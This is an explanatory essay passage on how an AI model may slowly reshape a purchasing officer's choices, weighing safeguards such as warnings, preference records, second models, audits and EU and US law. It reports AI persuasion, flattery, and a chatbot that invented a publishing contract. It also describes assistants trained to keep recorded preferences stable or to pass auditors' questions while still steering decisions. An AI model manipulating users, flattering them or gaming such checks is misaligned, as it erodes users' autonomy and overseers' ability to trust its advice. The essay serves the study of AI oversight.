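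| | Weight a year ago | Weight now | Three local laundries | One national firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50% | 30% | 9 | 6 |
| Reliability | 30% | 30% | 7 | 7 |
| Convenience | 20% | 40% | 4 | 9 |
| Total with old weights | | | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Total with present weights | | | 6.4 | 7.5 |

Both totals use the same bids, so her choice changed because her weights changed. Over the year, the assistant's summaries often mentioned the hours a single supplier would save. She may also have learned for herself that chasing three laundries for missing sheets wastes a morning. Nobody can tell from the contract how much of the change came from the assistant.

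### Labels and warnings

The officer already knows she is using an AI system, but knowing this may not make its advice less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

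Readers' support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet their support rose by almost the same amount as that of readers who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Older readers may be an exception, since they reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

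This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the messages argued from evidence and a reader can reasonably accept a good argument whoever wrote it. Few Americans had firm views on these policies, and attitudes to AI may have changed since the experiment in July 2024. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes mixed results. In one experiment, people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI, but such ratings don't reliably show whether a message changed people's minds.

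Warning people about an AI's bias may not protect them from it, even though a warning tells them more than a label does. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before and after the task, and that nothing helped. Most participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to The Transmitter, so they may not have thought the warning applied to what they were reading.

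People can also dislike a distortion and still accept it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated and more competent when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them.

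A more useful notice would show the officer what had changed, for example that the weight she gave convenience had doubled since last year and that most of the assistant's summaries had mentioned convenience. None of these experiments tested such a notice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A week's cooling-off period would do little to protect the officer, because she would spend the week using the assistant. Another kind of delay is to withhold the advice until she has made her own decision.

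In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) tested whether people do better if they answer alone before consulting AI. They gave 130 people in Britain two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People without AI got 33% of the answers right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. A third group answered alone before they could consult ChatGPT, and their score rose from 38% to 67% after they consulted it. This group used about twice as many of the available prompts as the group that had ChatGPT from the start.

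ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always correct, so the result shows that deciding first can help people use good advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) also tested bad advice. Participants had to identify which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate, and a simulated AI made the wrong suggestion a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestions with explanations, while others used designs that made them think first, for example by making them wait for the advice.

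When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations answered 8% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% for people who used the designs that made them think. People without AI got 49% of the same questions right. The designs therefore prevented some of the damage from bad advice, but people still did worse than if they had never seen it. Across all the questions, though, both groups with AI did better than people without it.

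The officer's workload matters too. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. With 30 minutes, people who began without AI wrote better essays than people who had it from the start, who also remembered less of the documents. With 10 minutes, people who had AI from the start wrote the better essays. An officer with forty contracts to check before Friday may do worse if her employer makes her decide before using AI.

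Deciding first also doesn't stop influence from building up. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer after each judgment. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgments became more biased. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, participants who made their own estimate first still gave the AI's figure about half the weight in their final answer. Time pressure increased the AI's influence.

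If the officer made her own choice first today, she would choose the national firm, because she already prefers it. Deciding first would have been more useful if she had started a year ago. It might have slowed the change in her preference, and it would have left dated decisions to compare with today's.

### A second model as an independent adviser

The officer could ask a different company's model for a second opinion. This takes little time or money, and the second model would have no record of her year with the first. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

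*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. They would have agreed only a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but a second opinion from another model may not become much more independent.

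Asking many models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A user who sees the models disagree can't easily tell which to believe.

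Repeating the question to one model is no better, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed the results of asking models the same questions 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions, when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard, so we can infer little from this figure about today's error rates.

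These tests all had correct answers, but the officer's choice depends on what she values, and models may share values as well as mistakes. For *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fitted the values developers try to train into their models. In one, contamination at a food factory is rising but still legal, and the managers can either keep monitoring it or halt production. Park put each dilemma to small versions of GPT and Claude 50 times. Both models chose the option that fitted those values every time.

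Park then added pressure towards the other option, such as a warning that the company faced bankruptcy. GPT changed its majority choice in 15 of 60 tests and Claude in one. Park explains this with a limit on how far a user's instructions can move a model from its default. If p₀ is the probability that the model picks its favoured option when the description is neutral, the distance to an even split between the two options is

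½ × ln(1 / (4 × p₀ × (1 − p₀)))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0.51 when p₀ is 0.9 and 1.61 when p₀ is 0.99, and it keeps growing as p₀ approaches one. If training allows the model to move only a short distance, a strong default prevents it from reaching the other option, however the user words her request.

The best evidence that training causes this comes from two versions of Meta's Llama model. Before the company trained it to follow instructions and behave safely, Llama favoured the option that fitted developers' values in 10 of the 20 dilemmas, and pressure reversed its choice in 20 of 30 tests. The trained version favoured that option in 19 dilemmas and reversed its choice in 5 of 57 tests. Training also changed whose interests the model put first. When Park asked each version to rank five groups affected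 by a decision, the original version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. The trained version put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time.

Agreement between two models can still be a good sign, since halting the food line may well be right. The models also differed on some subjects, including harm to outsiders, where pressure reversed GPT's choice in 78% of tests and Claude's in 11%. Park didn't test a choice between one supplier and several, so nobody knows how much a second model's priorities would differ from those of the officer's assistant.

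A second opinion also depends on the question the officer asks. If she writes that convenience matters most, even an independent and accurate adviser will recommend the national firm, just as a solicitor will help a willing client to sign. She would get a better test from a colleague who hasn't used the assistant and who sees the bids before hearing what she thinks.

### When an assistant should step aside

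Suppose the officer asks the assistant whether the hotels should renew their subscription to it. Its developer gains if they renew. A recusal rule could let the assistant list prices and contract terms but leave the comparison to a person.

A second model from the same developer would be a poor substitute. Kim and colleagues used some models to mark other models' answers and found that the marking models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. This didn't require any bias towards the developer, because the marking model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

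Advertising is harder to handle. If the national laundry firm buys advertisements from the assistant's developer, the assistant could decline to rank the laundry bids, but by then the officer has read a year of summaries about the benefits of a single supplier. She is like the school governors whose colleague left the room after a year of talking about buses. To protect her, the developer would also have to keep advertisers' interests out of all the earlier advice.

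Every AI developer has an interest in how AI is regulated, so any assistant's advice on the subject involves a conflict of interest, and switching to another company's assistant would not remove it. Refusing to discuss regulation would deprive people of help with a public question that affects them. An assistant could instead disclose its developer's interest and present the best arguments on each side with links to the sources, though this has the same weaknesses as other forms of disclosure.

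A broad recusal rule would make assistants much less useful. Large developers have investors, suppliers and customers in many industries, so an assistant that withdrew whenever its developer had any connection to a question could give little commercial advice. A short list of serious conflicts, such as the developer's own products and paying advertisers, would be easier to follow and to check. The list would not cover values the developer trained into the model for other reasons, since these involve no specific interest to declare.

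### Keeping a preference private

The officer could ask for the strongest case for each bid without saying which one she favours, so that the assistant can't flatter her by praising her favourite. This may protect her better than trying to spot flattery. The Transmitter reports that participants in other experiments often called flattering models "objective" or "fair" when the models merely echoed the participants' own views.

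She could also withhold personal facts. In the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, more people changed their rankings when the chatbot tailored its arguments to such facts. Withholding them might therefore prevent some of the influence, but some people who received untailored advice also moved towards the chatbot's ranking. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to influence, and they may also have the greatest need for advice that fits their circumstances.

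Withholding information from an assistant can make its advice less useful. Without the hotels' budget, for example, it may recommend something they can't afford. The officer can reduce this problem by stating the hotels' requirements without naming her own favourite, but after a year her past questions may reveal it. Assistants are also gaining access to more of this information. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 ChatGPT began to let users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" for later advice.

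Starting a new conversation with the assistant's memory off would help with this contract. But like a secret ballot, it would protect the preference she has now, including any part of it that the assistant shaped.

### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect. To fall under the ban, the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

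Article 5 could apply to influence that builds up slowly, because it doesn't require the manipulation to happen all at once. The recital that explains the ban mentions harms that accumulate over time, in a passage about exploiting vulnerable people. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the ban doesn't cover.

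The officer would still have a weak case. Accurate summaries that keep mentioning convenience look like persuasion, and a slightly more expensive laundry contract is unlikely to count as significant harm. She would also have to show that she would have chosen differently without the assistant. That is very hard without a record of her earlier preferences or a comparison with people who didn't use it.

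Some critics think the ban is too narrow. Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, argues that it misses many manipulative practices because it relies on mistaken ideas about human rationality and free will. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary on an earlier draft, warned that small influences on behaviour can add up to large-scale manipulation. It objected that the draft covered only subliminal techniques, but the final text covers more. The commentary also called for the law to treat lost time and lost autonomy as harms, but the Act doesn't list either.

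Since 2 August 2026, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the Act have required developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that computers can detect, although a 2026 amendment gives systems already on the market a little longer to comply. The officer already knows she is using an AI system, and Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her how the developer makes money from her choices or how her preferences have changed.

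New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. New York's law took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not talking to a human, though no more than once a day, and must repeat the reminder every three hours while the conversation continues. California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to give a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human and, every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break. Both states require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide.

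These laws come closer to addressing gradual influence in one respect, because they define a companion partly by its ability to sustain a relationship over many conversations. But they don't require anyone to check whether a user's wishes have changed. Someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes a day spends about 120 hours with it in a year without ever reaching a three-hour reminder. Both laws also exclude many business tools, so they probably wouldn't cover the officer's assistant.

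### Recording early preferences

The officer's employer could ask her to write down her weights before she starts using the assistant, and keep the record somewhere the assistant can't read or edit it. When she recommends the national firm a year later, a colleague could put her old weights into the same calculation and see that the local laundries would have won by 7.4 to 6.9. She would then have to explain why convenience now matters twice as much to her.

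Keeping the record takes perhaps an hour, plus a little time for each large contract. The main objection is that early preferences can be worse than later ones. A new officer may underestimate how much work three suppliers create, and an employer who held her to her first weights would stop her from learning. She should therefore explain any departure from the record but remain free to make it. Her explanation will be weak evidence on its own, because people readily invent reasons for newly acquired views. It is more useful if she can point to something a colleague can check, such as the number of missed deliveries.

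### Working without the assistant

Every few months, the officer could choose a supplier without the assistant. This would show whether she can still read a contract and compare bids by herself. It takes more time, and she may miss something the assistant would have caught, so her employer should start with small contracts.

One unaided decision is a poor test of whether her preferences have changed, because any change would persist after she closes the program. If the assistant's influence halved every three weeks, about as fast as one conversation's effect on political opinions faded, a day without the assistant would remove about 3% of the effect, and six weeks would remove three-quarters. Few employers would accept a break that long, and many would reasonably question whether the assistant was worth paying for.

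A break is more useful if the person deciding spends it hearing from other people. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes a security guard in southern China who wrote poems in his spare time. For months a chatbot praised his work, and it eventually promised him a publishing contract and a meeting to sign it, but the contract didn't exist. Few people had discussed his poems with him at such length. Ji argues that people can appear to choose freely while losing their capacity to form and question their own aims, and that other people and institutions help maintain this capacity. The case shows how an assistant can become someone's main source of opinion about what he wants, though one case can't show how often people lose this capacity.

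### Comparing users with non-users

A record can show that the officer has changed, but finding out whether assistants tend to cause such changes requires a comparison. Suppose the hotel chain has 40 purchasing officers and gives the assistant to 20 of them, chosen at random. After a year, the average weight on convenience has risen from 20% to 36% among officers with the assistant and from 20% to 29% among the rest. The assistant then accounts for about 7 points of the 16-point rise in the first group, and experience and other causes account for about 9.

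With so few people, the estimate would be rough. If the officers' individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the assistant's effect would run from about 1 to 13 points. The result would also be an average, so it wouldn't show how much of any one officer's change came from the assistant.

The chain would lose whatever time the assistant could have saved the other 20 officers. Officers without the assistant would also read reports that their colleagues had written with it, so the comparison would understate the effect. A developer could run a much larger comparison among its own customers, but it would need their consent, and outsiders would have to trust a company with an interest in finding no effect.

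### Changing advisers

If the officer switched assistants every few months, no single developer would influence her for a whole year. But she would lose time explaining the hotels' needs again, and the new assistant might push her in the same direction, since models share many errors and some values.

She might also choose a replacement that agreed with her existing views. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that when people picked AI advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards those that had recommended decisions in line with their own values. Her employer could avoid this by assigning the assistants, perhaps in random order, and comparing the decisions she makes with each.

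An assistant can also change without anyone choosing a new one, because developers update their models. Park recommends testing a model again after every update. An employer who skips this testing may believe the officer has used one model all year when she has used several, each with different defaults.

### Outside audits

An auditor could send the assistant thousands of pairs of bids that differ in only one respect and measure how often it favours a single supplier. She could also swap the names of the national firm and the local laundries to see whether the recommendation follows the name. Park's method of putting the same dilemma to a model 50 times under different kinds of pressure could show which recommendations users can't get.

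Auditors should look at what users decide as well as how satisfied they are. A developer that surveyed users only about their trust would have missed the effect of tailoring that Rahman and colleagues found.

Good audits are expensive and need access to real conversations, which may contain private or commercial information. A system that adapts to each user may also behave differently with an invented customer than with a real user it has kept notes on for a year. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest.

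A developer can also lose customers by fixing a problem. Röttger and colleagues trained models to score AI-assisted text and used them to reduce the distortions that writers had objected to, but writers accepted the resulting text less often. A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to leave such a distortion alone, and an audit without the power to require changes may achieve little.

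### When the safeguard itself becomes a target

The AI researcher Ramana Kumar has raised a problem for all of these methods. He asks how people with a lot of control over someone can respect that person's wishes when they can manipulate any sign of those wishes, even by accident. A babysitter who knows a child well can predict what she will notice, feel and ask for in each room of the house. He can let her choose freely and still decide the outcome by choosing the room. Good intentions don't solve the problem, because he has to put her in some room and his choice will affect what she asks for.

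The officer's recorded weights are one such sign. Suppose a developer responds to criticism by training its assistant to keep users' weights stable. The officer's weights then stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. But the assistant's summaries mention every late delivery by the local laundries and few by the national firm, so she lowers the laundries' reliability score from 7 to 5. Their total falls from 7.4 to 6.8, just below the national firm's 6.9. She signs the same contract, and the record shows no change in her preferences.

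The other methods can fail in the same way. A developer that knows the auditor's questions can train a model to answer them well. Someone who tells his advisers that he wants frank criticism gives flatterers a reason to sound frank. Even an objection from the officer may mean little if the assistant's earlier advice determined what she would object to.

Kumar's argument shows that no single measure can prove that someone's wishes are her own, but not that all measures are equally easy to manipulate. A developer would find it much harder to pass a comparison with a sealed record of the officer's preferences, a colleague's check of the delivery logs and an auditor's secret questions all at once, especially if it never used the findings in training. Today's assistants also have far less control over an adult than a babysitter has over a small child. The officer can telephone the laundries, and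 she has worked with some of their drivers for years.

Kumar suspects that the only full solution is to reduce the difference in power as far as possible. He also stresses that people need room to change their minds and to seek a remedy afterwards. The hotel chain can do some of this without new technology. It could sign the laundry contract for one year instead of three, and let the assistant collect the bids while the officer and a colleague rank them. A shorter contract may cost more, though, and ranking bids by hand takes longer. The chain would also have to keep enough people who know how to rank them.
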